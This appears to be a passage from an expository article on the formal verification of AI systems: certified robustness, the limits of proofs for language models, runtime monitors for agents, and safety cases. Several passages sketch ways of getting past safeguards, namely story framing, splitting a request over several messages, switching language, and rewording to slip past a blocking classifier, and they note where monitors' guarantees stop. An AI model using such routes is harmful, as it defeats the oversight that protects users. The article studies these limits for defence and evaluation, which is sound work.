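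Kekatos and colleagues also discuss the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year. They think both laws create a demand for evidence that an auditor can check, and that formal methods could meet part of it. But only five of the 121 works in their survey concern regulation, and none of those five applies a formal method directly. They also cite studies that found current audits inconsistent and technically shallow. A proof can show that a system meets a precisely stated technical requirement, but someone must first turn a phrase like "an appropriate level of robustness" into a formula. Other evidence is needed to show that a company trained its staff or responds to complaints.

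### Large language models

Kekatos and colleagues describe methods that prove a text classifier's answer stays the same under every combination of permitted word replacements. If each of 20 words has eight permitted replacements, the proof covers 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions of the sentence.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound than the networks in most of these experiments. They multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and tracking only each number's range gives loose bounds here too. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x can't be negative, but multiplying the two ranges gives anything from −1 to 1.

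Model size may not remain the main obstacle. Murray mentions recent work that applies certificates based on Lipschitz constants to models with billions of parameters. Those certificates still concern small changes to a classifier's input. Kekatos and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, consider it impractical for now to prove something about a whole system that contains a large language model.

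Even a perfect proof of this kind would show little about whether a language model is safe. A classifier should usually keep its answer when the input changes slightly, but a chatbot can reword its answer without doing any harm. A consistent answer can also be harmful. For example, a model that explains how to make a poison, however the user phrases the request, is robust in exactly the sense that a verifier would prove.

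People who want to misuse a model can also go beyond synonyms by inventing a story, spreading a request over several messages or switching to another language. In fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues point to an attack in which someone presents a genuine photograph as if it showed a different event. The photograph itself is unchanged, so no region around it describes the attack. A suitable property would have to connect the photograph, the claim about it and the context. Even a claim that follows logically from true evidence can mislead, because readers infer more than it states.

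The closed-loop problem arises again when a model acts as an agent. The model might read a web page, run a program and send an email, and each action affects what it reads next. A proof about its first response therefore doesn't cover later ones.

Some narrower guarantees are achievable. Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against written rules, such as a rule that an agent may send customer data only after a person has approved it. A monitor can enforce this rule without analysing the network, provided that it can recognize customer data. If it relies on another language model to do so, the guarantee doesn't cover data that the model misses. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, lets a system abstain and can limit the error rate among the answers it gives, as long as new inputs resemble the ones used to set it up.

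Handing part of the task to a program that can prove its answers also helps. VeriFin, another system in the survey, translates financial claims into formulas and checks them against companies' official filings. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. If the 600 were a random sample, its true error rate on such claims is probably below 0.5%. That is a good result for a narrow task where the evidence consists of numbers in known documents.

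A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For large language models, the evidence comes mainly from experiments and safeguards. Developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as finding ways to break into computers, and hire people to try to get around its protections. They also restrict who can use the model and monitor what it does. None of this covers all inputs, so the argument depends on how hard the testers tried and on whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

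Local proofs could still support one part of a safety argument. Many systems use a small classifier to block dangerous requests, and a verifier might prove that swapping in synonyms from a fixed list cannot get a particular blocked request past it. The proof would rule out that easy attack for that request, but it would not cover a user who rewrites the whole sentence. The developer would need other evidence that the classifier, or a later safeguard, stops such rewrites.
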